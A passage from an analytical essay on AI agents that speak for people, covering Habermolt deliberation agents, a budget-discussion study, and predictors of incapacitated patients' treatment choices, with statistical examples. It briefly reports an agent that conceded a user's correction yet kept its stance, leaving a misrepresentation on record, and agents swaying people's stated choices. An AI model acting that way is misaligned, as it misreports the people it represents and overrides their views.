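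The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from her profile. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and they forbid presenting both sides or using "however" and other hedges. If the profile gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. The researchers wanted each user's actual position instead of a balanced summary. But Nadia's position has two sides. If her profile contains more about her son's sleep than about the state, the agent will probably call for a ban and leave out her doubts.

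The agent can also read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement of up to three sentences. Every agent ranks the candidate statements by how well they fit its user's values, whether they address the question, and whether they take a clear position. The Schulze method then picks a winner from these rankings. The Habermas Machine uses the same method, but there people write their own opinions and make the final ranking themselves.

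Deliberations on Habermolt run for weeks, so new candidates can arrive after agents have ranked the others. The platform inserts a new candidate at the median rank of the existing rankings. Suppose three other agents have ranked statements A to D when Nadia's agent proposes N.

| Agent | Ranking before | Ranking with N inserted |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | A, B, N, C, D |
| Second | B, C, A, D | B, C, N, A, D |
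| Third | D, B, C, A | D, B, N, C, A |

Among these three agents, N beats A, C and D by two to one and loses only to B, so it is in second place before any of them has judged it. In general, a new statement beats every statement that most agents have placed in the lower half of their rankings and loses to every statement that most have placed in the upper half. This is reasonable as a temporary placement because a new statement rarely wins on arrival. If the placement lasts, though, the result depends partly on preferences that no agent or user has expressed.

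### Opinions that sound alike

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and their colleagues evaluated the platform by comparing opinions that agents wrote without the user's involvement with opinions that came from an interview on the topic itself. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the autonomous opinions averaged 0.745 and the interview-based ones 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

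Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers mention that language models can perform worse with longer prompts, but call the connection speculative. The studies of digital twins suggest a simpler explanation: more information about a person helps mainly when it is closely related to the new question. The agent would learn little about Nadia's view of a social media ban from ten pages on her work and her views on taxes, so it would fall back on the model's default answer. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, warn that an agent whose user never corrects it ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

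Similar opinions may still be accurate. Thirty-six people who want the same thing could truthfully begin their opinions with the same words, especially when the instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence. Conversely, an agent could write a highly distinctive opinion that its user rejects. Measures of text similarity can also wrongly count shared wording as agreement, as the standard text model that Blair, Procaccia and Tambe tested did.

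The comparison also uses a small, partly self-selected sample. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who do an interview about a social media ban probably have more particular views on it than people who don't. Their opinions might have been more varied even without the interview. To separate the effect of the interview from self-selection, the platform could interview a random half of the users who join a deliberation and compare the opinions written for each half.

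### Asking the people represented

A more direct way to measure misrepresentation is to ask users whether the agent got them right. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes, for example, these were better detection, public education, penalties, and a right to have content removed. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

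- In one, an agent interviewed the participant briefly and then represented them in a discussion with four other agents.
- In another, the participant joined the discussion directly, with four AI agents playing the other members.
- In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget on its own.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 for being represented by an agent, 7.6 for taking part themselves, and 6.1 for the single model. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between the first two ratings. One participant wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People can therefore miss taking part even when they have no objection to what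 an agent says for them.

Anthis and colleagues report that, in questionnaires after each process, agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when a single model replaced direct discussion. The same calculation with their effect sizes gives 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end, and 40% for ratings during the discussions. In the "direct" discussion, participants talked only with machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinions were evenly split.

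This is better evidence about representation than a similarity score, but it comes from paid participants who answered questions about each process right after it ended. Many of Habermolt's users may never read what their agents write, and nobody has asked them whether it is accurate.

### Models judging group statements

No users rated the group statements in Habermolt's evaluation either. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the same opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For representativeness, each judge read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement fitted them better than a baseline statement that a model had written in one step. For actionability, each judge scored the statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table gives GPT-5.4-mini's verdict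 first.

| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |

A statement scores 2 if it gives a direction without specifics, such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". Habermolt's winning statements scored around 2 even though every agent had instructions to rank vague statements low. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, in which bland statements win because nobody objects to them. The ranking method guarantees only a winner, though they write that it guarantees a consensus.

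The researchers conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement that names an actor and a deadline will lose some supporters. GPT-5.4-mini's scores strongly support this. In Claude Haiku's scores, the specific statements were nearly as representative as Habermolt's own, so the size of the trade-off depends on which model does the scoring. With only ten deliberations, it is hard to tell which model's scores are closer to what users would think.

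Both judges also fail to detect omissions in the agent's profile, because they compare the statement with that profile and the agent's opinion. If Nadia's profile omits her doubts about state control, a statement that ignores those doubts will look faithful to her views.

### Eight users out of 91

The main defence of Habermolt is that Nadia can correct all of this. Low and Duys criticize earlier digital twins because people had no further say once their twin existed. On their platform, users can change their profile, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the platform recalculates the group's result immediately. This improves on the Brazilian and Swiss experiments, where people never saw the models' predictions of their choices.

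Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight (9%) had ever revised one. With so few users, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 5% to 16%. Of the opinions, 82% were never revised.

The researchers describe their arrangement as "lazy consensus", a term for procedures in which silence counts as agreement. Silence would be good evidence of agreement if most users read what their agents wrote. Suppose instead that agents misrepresent 30 users out of 100, and only one user in ten reads the opinion and corrects it if it is wrong. The platform receives three corrections, and 27 of the 97 silent users are misrepresented. A user's silence therefore lowers the chance that the agent misrepresented them only from 30% to 28%, and it is even weaker evidence that the user consented to what the agent wrote.

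Users who turned on autonomous participation consented to a general arrangement. The launch text for *Habermolt* told them that their agent would join deliberations "without you having to do anything". Nadia could agree to that without approving a particular opinion on social media, and she may not even know that the deliberation exists.

Nothing important depended on these deliberations, and Low and Duys suspect that this is why so few users checked. The low rate therefore doesn't show that people would ignore an agent when more was at stake. But very few investors took part in the Vanguard pilot, even though real money was at stake.

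There is a little evidence on what users object to when they do look. In 12 exchanges where users told an agent what it had got wrong, they often asked it to soften a claim, for instance by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others asked it to add something it had left out, such as support for open-source models alongside proprietary ones. The ban on hedges and two-sided opinions may well cause both kinds of error. One user found the text incomprehensible and asked for plainer language.

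Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had rewritten part of the agent's new draft by hand. In one of the other three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. The platform's records show an uncorrected opinion for that user, just as they would for someone who was happy with it. About half of the corrections followed an email that pointed users to opinions they were likely to dispute, so they are weak evidence of how often people would check unprompted.

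### Corrections that come too late

Suppose Nadia eventually reads her profile and adds that she distrusts state control of teenagers' lives. Her agent will use the new profile in later deliberations. But it may already have taken part in five others on children and technology, and she has to find and edit each of those opinions herself because the platform doesn't apply her correction to them. The agent is meant to save her work, but the more it does for her, the more she has to correct.

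Automatically applying every correction to old opinions would create a different problem, because Habermolt can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. If the agent misunderstood Nadia, its earlier opinions were wrong from the start and should change. If she has changed her mind since, they were accurate when the agent wrote them, and she may want them to stand. The researchers propose asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind" when they make a revision.

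They also want to divide the profile into separate items, each linked to the opinions it has influenced. Nadia could then correct one item and see which five opinions it affects. Neither change would help once a group had acted on a statement. If a school had already banned phones because of the statement, recalculating the result would not lift the ban.

### How the interview shapes the view

Correction is least useful when the interview itself has influenced what a person thinks. Low and Duys give the example of a parent in the social media deliberation who leans toward a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers can do online. Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers predicts this kind of shift.

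Nadia would probably not notice the effect when she reviewed her profile. She would recognize her own words about her son's sleep and approve them, but the profile would not show the question that the agent had failed to ask. The agent also decides which of her remarks to save and how to interpret the vague ones, and every later opinion on the subject starts from those choices.

Low and Duys suggest borrowing from research on AI tutors, where researchers have to distinguish helping a student reach her own understanding from giving her one. They also point to a research method that ties every claim about what people believe to quotations from them. Quotations would show whether the agent had misread Nadia, but not whether its questions had steered her. To detect steering, the agent could raise both considerations in a random order, and the researchers could check whether the order changes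 people's answers. If it does, the profile should record that the person is torn, and the agent should be allowed to say so.

### The builders' remedies

Low and Duys agree with much of this criticism. They say they designed revision as an afterthought and now consider it the part that matters most. Their technical remedy is an agent that can distinguish between having a basis for speaking and guessing. Their social remedy is to hold deliberations that matter enough for people to come back and check. They also propose prompts while users are already on the site, more frequent reminders, and an extra alert when the risk of misrepresentation is high.

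The alerts have the same weakness as the confidence filter in the Polis example. The email that Low and Duys tried showed users the position that their agent predicted they were most likely to dispute. If the agent confidently misstates one of Nadia's opinions, the email will not include it. Adding a few randomly chosen opinions would catch some of these errors. If most people answered, it would also give the researchers an estimate they currently lack of how often agents misrepresent their users.

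Low and Duys acknowledge that people can also manipulate the system, for instance by sending in several agents or giving one a more extreme position. Anthis and colleagues measured a milder version of this in thousands of budget discussions between agents for simulated people. In the version that used only Google's Gemini models, taking part in a discussion brought the group's budget 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's own preference, compared with budgets from groups they weren't in. Every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. By that estimate, an agent that wrote 100 words per message instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of taking part. Habermolt's agents rank statements instead of debating, so these figures don't apply to it, but knowing how to instruct an agent could give some users more influence there too.

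Low and Duys share Schneier and Sanders' worry that citizens could lose the habit of debate, and they mention other developers building tools to help people practise finding consensus. They also accept that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

Their central reply is that agents are for decisions where consulting people would take too many resources, such as when a tenants' committee considers a rent increase, and are "not to replace the humans already in the room". Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and their agents had instructions not to accept or reject proposals on a person's behalf.

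An imperfect agent may well be better than nothing for a tenant whom nobody would have asked. But a committee that has heard from six tenants knows that it hasn't heard from the other 54. If agents submit opinions for all 60, the committee may believe it has consulted the whole building, even if most tenants have never read what their agents wrote. The committee would have a better idea of what it had heard if the platform reported, next to the group statement, how many tenants had read and approved their agent's opinion.

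## Predicting the treatment choices of patients who cannot decide

A committee that doubts what an agent wrote for a tenant can ask the tenant, but doctors often have nobody to ask. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key decision about their treatment was due. Somebody else must then decide, because continuing the present treatment is also a decision.

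*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors saved her life, but the lack of oxygen had severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She never wrote an advance directive, which would have recorded how she wanted doctors to treat her if she lost capacity. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

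### A factual question and a moral claim

Relatives who decide for a patient are usually supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this standard into two steps. The first is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had the capacity to decide. The second is the moral claim that this is the right decision. A model can help only with the factual question.

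Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order of priority for deciding on a patient's behalf. Wishes the patient expressed in advance come first. Without them, relatives use substituted judgment, which means they try to work out what she would presumably want from her values, earlier choices and remarks. If they know nothing about these, they follow the best-interest standard and choose whatever would benefit her most.

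Many relatives don't put the patient's preferences first. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made treatment decisions for a patient who could not. Five would not use a predictor, because they had gone by the patient's best interests rather than by what the patient would have chosen. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A more accurate prediction of what the patient would have chosen would not change much for surrogates who don't think they should decide on that basis.

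### How often relatives are right

Researchers use hypothetical cases to test surrogates' predictions because an unconscious patient can't say what he wants. They might ask a patient whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stopped during a long coma, and separately ask his surrogate to predict his answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

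Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and several studies found that physicians were less accurate than either. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help in the studies Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed. *I Wish I Knew*, which examines what older adults know about their partners' wishes, reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

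An accuracy of 68% also means little without the base rate. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered four scenarios about a stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. In the scenario that offered a drug to dissolve blood clots, the surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

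The researchers corrected for this with the kappa statistic, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance if each said yes at the same overall rate as before:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18.$$

This was the best result of the four scenarios, and the worst was −0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In another scenario, 43 patients would have joined a clinical trial, but their surrogates correctly predicted this for only nine of them.

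Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", and that a predictor would only have to be somewhat more accurate to be useful. The stroke study supports this description once we adjust for the base rate. The raw figure of 68% does not, and it is harder for a predictor to beat than chance.

### A rule based on other people

Shalowitz and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as accurately as the surrogates did. Earlier surveys had found that most Americans regard a life in which they can't reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. So the rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and refuses it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so for these the rule used whether the prognosis was described as positive or negative.

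The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because the scenarios that qualified for the comparison were easier, about familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation.

The rule and the surrogates may make different mistakes even though they are equally accurate. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults would not have wanted doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for everyone in that situation, so it is wrong about the other 25%. A surrogate might know that her brother is one of the exceptions.

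In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations, and would record their age, sex, religion, education, health, general attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would choose from the answers of people with similar characteristics. Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the estimate:

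- as an aid to discussion between doctors and relatives,
- as a weak default, which applies unless a surrogate objects,
- or as a strong default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think that it contradicts the patient's values.

The first version trained by machine learning came eleven years later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added richer data about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, at up to 70.6%. How much of this accuracy reflects knowledge of individuals again depends on the base rate. If 65% of the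 participants had wanted CPR, predicting that everyone wanted it would have been 65% accurate, less than six points below the best model.

### A model of one person

The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, would use data about the individual patient instead of data about a group. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, in this case texts by or about the patient. These could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, medical records, and even purchasing and browsing histories. Better still, people could answer questions about hypothetical treatments while they are well, or play games that make them trade one value against another. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could add what they know.

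The developers could give medical records more weight than shopping records by showing the model the medical records more often during training. Earp and colleagues want the model to predict which treatment the patient would choose, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would want her family involved. For S, it might predict a high chance that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women her age would not.

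*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes the resulting competition as a "race for Px", in which each new predictor uses more detailed data than the last. When Earp and colleagues defended the idea in 2026, they had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's medical school is developing one, which its page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes as a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities through scenarios and shows the values behind each recommendation.

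### What language models have predicted so far

The 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users, mentioned on the Singapore page, comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025). Sim, Quek and colleagues held workshops with 15 people aged 40 and over. The participants told an agent running on GPT-4o which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR before the agent gave its recommendation and reasons, and then said whether they agreed with it.

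Participants ended up agreeing with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant first chose, and the participant then switched. The agent matched the original choices in only 56 cases (74.7%). A participant who changes her mind after reading good reasons may have reached a more considered judgment, or the agent may simply have talked her into it. In either case, the 86.7% figure doesn't measure how well the agent would predict the choices of an unconscious patient, who can't read its reasons.

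The agent's advantage over a rule that uses no personal data was also small. The first two scenarios had a fairly good prognosis, and the other three described advanced decline. A rule that predicts "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions Sim and colleagues recorded, three fewer than the agent.

Other tests have used choices between treatments that differ in several ways. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. With 28 earlier choices to learn from, GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. When the researchers varied the number of earlier choices, its accuracy was 53% with five, barely above chance, and 64% with ten, after which more examples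 made little difference. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after five.

Both studies used synthetic patients, with answers generated from data on real patients. These answers may well be more regular than a frightened person's. The kidney study also didn't test how well predictions work without any earlier choices. Since one choice can't reveal much about anybody, most of the 75.5% probably comes from options that nearly everyone would prefer.

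*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) makes the comparison that the other studies lack, but on a different question: which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers gave language models 20 of a respondent's own decisions and asked them to predict the next ones. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4% accuracy in one version of the test and 76.1% in the other.

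| Test | Whose choices | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% | 50% by guessing |
| Accepting a kidney | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% with five earlier choices | 75.5% with one |
| CPR | 15 workshop participants | 74.7% | 70.7% for a simple rule |
| Allocating a kidney | Survey respondents | Little or no gain from 20 examples | 82.4% for a small neural network |

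These results show that a person's earlier choices can contain enough information to predict later ones, and that a language model doesn't necessarily extract it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones would probably score higher. None of the four tests used a model fine-tuned on a patient's own writings and records, so the personalized predictor that Earp and colleagues describe remains untested.

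### A statistic about other people

Suppose S's husband learns from a predictor that most women her age would refuse the feeding tube. He may reply that S was not like most women. Some philosophers go further and hold that a decision made for her should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered, and she would be unlikely to consult a survey. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications for arguments on either side and found that threats to autonomy were a recurring theme among the critics.

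One reply is that relatives also reason from groups. A husband who says that nobody would want to live like that is using a vaguer statistic. Another reply is that patients may want a statistical predictor used. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9% would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide. Respecting patients' preferences about how the decision is made would mean using a predictor for them but not for the 15.2% who objected.

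Earp and colleagues replied in 2024 by personalizing the data, but Mertes points out that a fine-tuned model still draws probabilistic inferences from patterns in groups. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, argue that respecting autonomy requires understanding the patient's reasons, and that only people who have shared her life can understand them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't form all of their preferences by reasoning.

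The objection is right that a correct prediction can leave out something that matters. If the model is right about S because she happens to resemble other women her age, she gets the treatment she wanted, but her own values played no part in the decision. The same is true when her husband guesses correctly. The objection is therefore a reason to look for evidence of what S herself thought, but it doesn't favor relatives who have no such evidence.

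### Preferences that change with illness

When healthy people say what they would want after a stroke, they too are making a prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review that found most patients' end-of-life wishes are stable, but about 30% change unpredictably. Wilkinson and colleagues recall Hannah Jones, a girl with heart failure whose refusal of a transplant made the news in Britain in 2008. She later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind.

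This makes the factual question ambiguous. Wilkinson and colleagues ask what the patient would decide in her current circumstances, while Earp and colleagues often describe their target as the preferences she held when she was last autonomous. If a keen runner always said he would rather die than lose the use of his legs, but a few months of paralysis would have changed his mind, the two questions have opposite answers. Even a perfect model of his old emails could only be used to answer the second.

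To deal with such changes, some of the same researchers have proposed a "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's outlook might develop in different futures. People's forecasts of their own feelings are unreliable, so training the model on those forecasts would be circular. It would instead use evidence about how similar people responded once they were ill. But this brings back the statistics about other people that personalization was supposed to replace, because S's writings can't show how she would have adapted to an illness she had never had.

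Earp and colleagues (2026) explain why predictions from any method are difficult to check. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and she can't confirm the prediction now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the capacity to decide. Researchers could make predictions from older data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask again after any recovery. This would at least measure how many predictions go out of date, which studies of healthy volunteers can't do.

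### What families want to keep

Of the 26 experienced surrogates in the interview study, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Refolo and colleagues report a related worry that predictors would shift power from families to doctors.

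Supporters reply that a predictor could relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a death. Critics have questioned this, and a son might feel worse if he decided against the prediction. Relatives keep their authority if the prediction is only an aid to discussion, but they would have to argue against it if it were a strong default.

Part of the disagreement is about whether patients care more about which decision is made or who makes it, a question Shalowitz and colleagues raised in 2007. Some people would rather have their wife decide, even if she gets it wrong. A predictor that overrules her doesn't give them what they wanted, however accurately it predicts their choice of treatment. The survey that found 78.9% support doesn't settle this, because respondents were asked whether the predictor should be part of the process, not whether it should prevail.

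The argument about families also does not apply to patients who have no family. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' workshops could not name anyone they would trust with such a decision. Without a predictor, a public guardian who has never met them may decide for them.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient's digital records contain evidence about her as an individual. The predictor is meant to match what she would have chosen and to base its answer on such evidence.

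Suppose a patient, S, once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family can read the message, so they don't need a model fine-tuned on her texts to predict her choice. The model is also a worse guide than the message, because fine-tuning loses the date, the recipient and whether S was joking. Giving important texts more weight in training doesn't help, because anyone who knows which texts are important can read them.

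If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer from patterns it learned from other people's texts. Like Rid and Wendler's predictor, it will then be inferring S's choice from information about other people. That predictor's answer is presented as a statistical estimate, whereas a model fine-tuned on S's emails writes in her style, so her parents may think they are hearing from their daughter even though the content comes from other people.

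Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records using vector search, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together. The family and doctors would see the patient's exact words with their date, source and context, sorted into statements for and against the treatment, and would interpret them themselves.

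This is a sensible tool, but it also relies on a model's judgment. Sorting statements into for and against is stance detection, which raises all the problems that the bus-lane complaint did. A search that treats similar wording as similar views, as the standard text model did in Blair, Procaccia and Tambe's test, could retrieve the right messages but put them on the wrong side. Relatives also wouldn't see any messages the search missed.

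Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's article, so it doesn't answer the dilemma in this form, but their proposal suggests the reply that evidence comes in degrees. Suppose S never mentioned feeding tubes, but she refused painkillers that made her drowsy, left hospital early against advice, and told her sister that their grandfather should have been allowed to go. Each of these is weak evidence, but together they may be fairly strong. Marchegiani would have the family weigh them. A model could weigh them instead, and experiments are needed to show which does it better. In the kidney study, the neural network's results support using a model, since none of the 20 decisions it learned from stated the answer to the next one, while the language models' results support Marchegiani.

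Her warning about misleading answers is harder to dismiss, but developers could test for the problem by running the prediction for S twice, with and without S's writings. If the result is 70% both times, they should tell the family that the figure describes women like S and that her writings did not affect it.

Earp and colleagues base much of their defence on comparison. They concede that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, but people are sensitive to framing too, so the question is which method makes fewer mistakes. They also expect the models' success at predicting other preferences to carry over to medicine, and cite an accuracy of about 85% for the Stanford digital twins. Marchegiani, who cites 84%, objects that each twin's prompt contained a whole interview, whereas years of emails would not fit in a prompt. Both treat this figure, a normalized accuracy, as the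 share of correct answers. Only the Swiss study has so far compared a personalized model with relatives on medical choices, and its model was not a language model.

### A prediction of 70% and a daughter who disagrees

Viktor is 74 and has been on a ventilator since a severe stroke. He left no directive. A predictor estimates a 70% probability that he would refuse further ventilation, but his daughter Lena says he would want to go on. How much should her testimony change the estimate?

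Assume that the 70% is well calibrated for patients like Viktor, and that Lena is as accurate as the average surrogate in the systematic review. If Viktor would refuse, there is a 32% chance that she would wrongly say "continue". If he would want to continue, there is a 68% chance that she would say so. The odds of refusal are then

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.32}{0.68} \approx 1.10,$$

which is a probability of 52%. One average relative is enough to turn a 70% prediction into something close to a coin toss. The result depends heavily on what Lena's opinion is based on.

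| What Lena contributes | Probability that Viktor would refuse |
|---|---|
| Only what the predictor already used, such as his age and religion | 70% |
| Her own impression, with 68% accuracy | 52% |
| Her own impression, with 78% accuracy | 40% |
| A remark ten times as likely from a man who would want to continue | 19% |

For the last row, suppose Lena remembers that Viktor visited a friend on a ventilator last spring and said on the way home, "If that's me, give me every chance." This is much better evidence than her general impression of him. It is also a wish that Viktor expressed himself, so it comes first in the order of priority, and a prediction should be used only if there is doubt about what he said or meant. The factor of ten is a guess, and the doctors would have to ask when Viktor said this, how seriously, and whether anyone else heard it. Lena may also have her own reasons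 to remember it that way.

Rid and Wendler's three roles lead to different outcomes. If the prediction is an aid to discussion, the doctors tell Lena about the 70% and she decides. If it is a weak default, her objection is enough to set it aside, whatever the objection is based on. If it is a strong default, her impression would probably not count as a compelling reason and the ventilator would be switched off, even though the probability is only 52% once her view is included. The remark in the car might well be enough to keep the ventilator on.

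At 52%, the prediction doesn't tell the doctors what Viktor would choose, so the moral claim that his choice should settle the matter can't guide them. They could decide based on his best interests instead. They could also wait, since they can stop the ventilator next week but can't undo stopping it today. But if they wait, there is about an even chance that they are giving him treatment he would have refused.

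### Helping people choose beforehand

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into making such cases rarer. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because the patient formed and expressed the preference herself. They add a moral reason from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who completes a directive is making a decision as well as giving evidence of her wishes, just as someone who signs a will decides who gets the house.

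Few people complete advance directives, and many directives are too vague for the situation that eventually arises. Efforts to encourage planning have had mixed results. Mertes suspects that collecting enough data for an accurate personal predictor would still be more work than helping people to write directives.

A predictor could also fill in a draft directive while the person is still well, so that she can correct it. Ballantyne and Style suggested this, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. It answers several of the objections, because she can supply her own reasons, her family can take part, and an answer based on strangers' texts does less harm if she notices and deletes it. Sim and colleagues' workshops suggest that working through scenarios helps people find out what they want. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference, and one said that the scenarios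 brought out "minute nuances" that a multiple-choice form would have missed.

The workshops also show the risk that an agent will sway people's choices. In nine of the 19 cases where the agent's recommendation contradicted a participant's choice, the participant ended up agreeing with the agent. Someone who starts from a completed draft may be even easier to sway, and if she is as busy as most of Habermolt's users, she may leave the draft unchanged. Sim and colleagues had people record their own choice before the agent revealed its recommendation. A tool for writing advance directives could do the same and keep both answers, so that a doctor reading the document years later can see what the patient chose unprompted and what she accepted afterwards.

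## When a prediction may stand as a decision

A draft directive becomes a patient's decision when she reads and signs it. Until then, it is only a prediction, however accurate. Each of the other cases also has a point at which a model's output could start to count as a decision, and the table compares what happens at that point.

| Case | What the model predicts | Checked against | Can the person correct it? | Effect | Without the model |
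|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Missing votes | Votes participants had cast | Only by voting herself | Could fill in the tallies | Gaps, or the comment's average |
| Digital twins | Survey answers | The same person's answers | No | Research findings | A survey, or no data |
| Simulated deliberation | Opinions after discussion | Results of a real poll | No | None so far | A real poll, or first impressions |
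| Habermas Machine | Rankings of draft statements | Participants' own rankings | Yes, in the final ranking | Selects the drafts people read | A human mediator |
| Voting proxies | Policy choices or whole ballots | Choices people had already made | Not in the experiments | Would cast or inform votes | No vote from people who stay away |
| Habermolt | Opinions and rankings | Text similarity and other models' verdicts | Yes, at any time | Selects a group statement | Silence from most users |
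| Patient predictors | Treatment choices | Answers to hypothetical cases | No | Anything from advice to a strong default | Relatives or a guardian decide |

Correcting a prediction is easiest on Habermolt, where little depends on it, and impossible in the hospital, where a life may depend on it. But the patient predictor is also the easiest to justify, because somebody has to decide and the patient can't. In the other six cases, the people concerned could answer for themselves if they had the time or somebody paid for the survey.

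People who want predictions to count as decisions usually argue that a good enough proxy would make fewer mistakes than voters do. This argument gets stronger as models improve, so it is worth testing in its strongest form, with a predictor that makes no mistakes.

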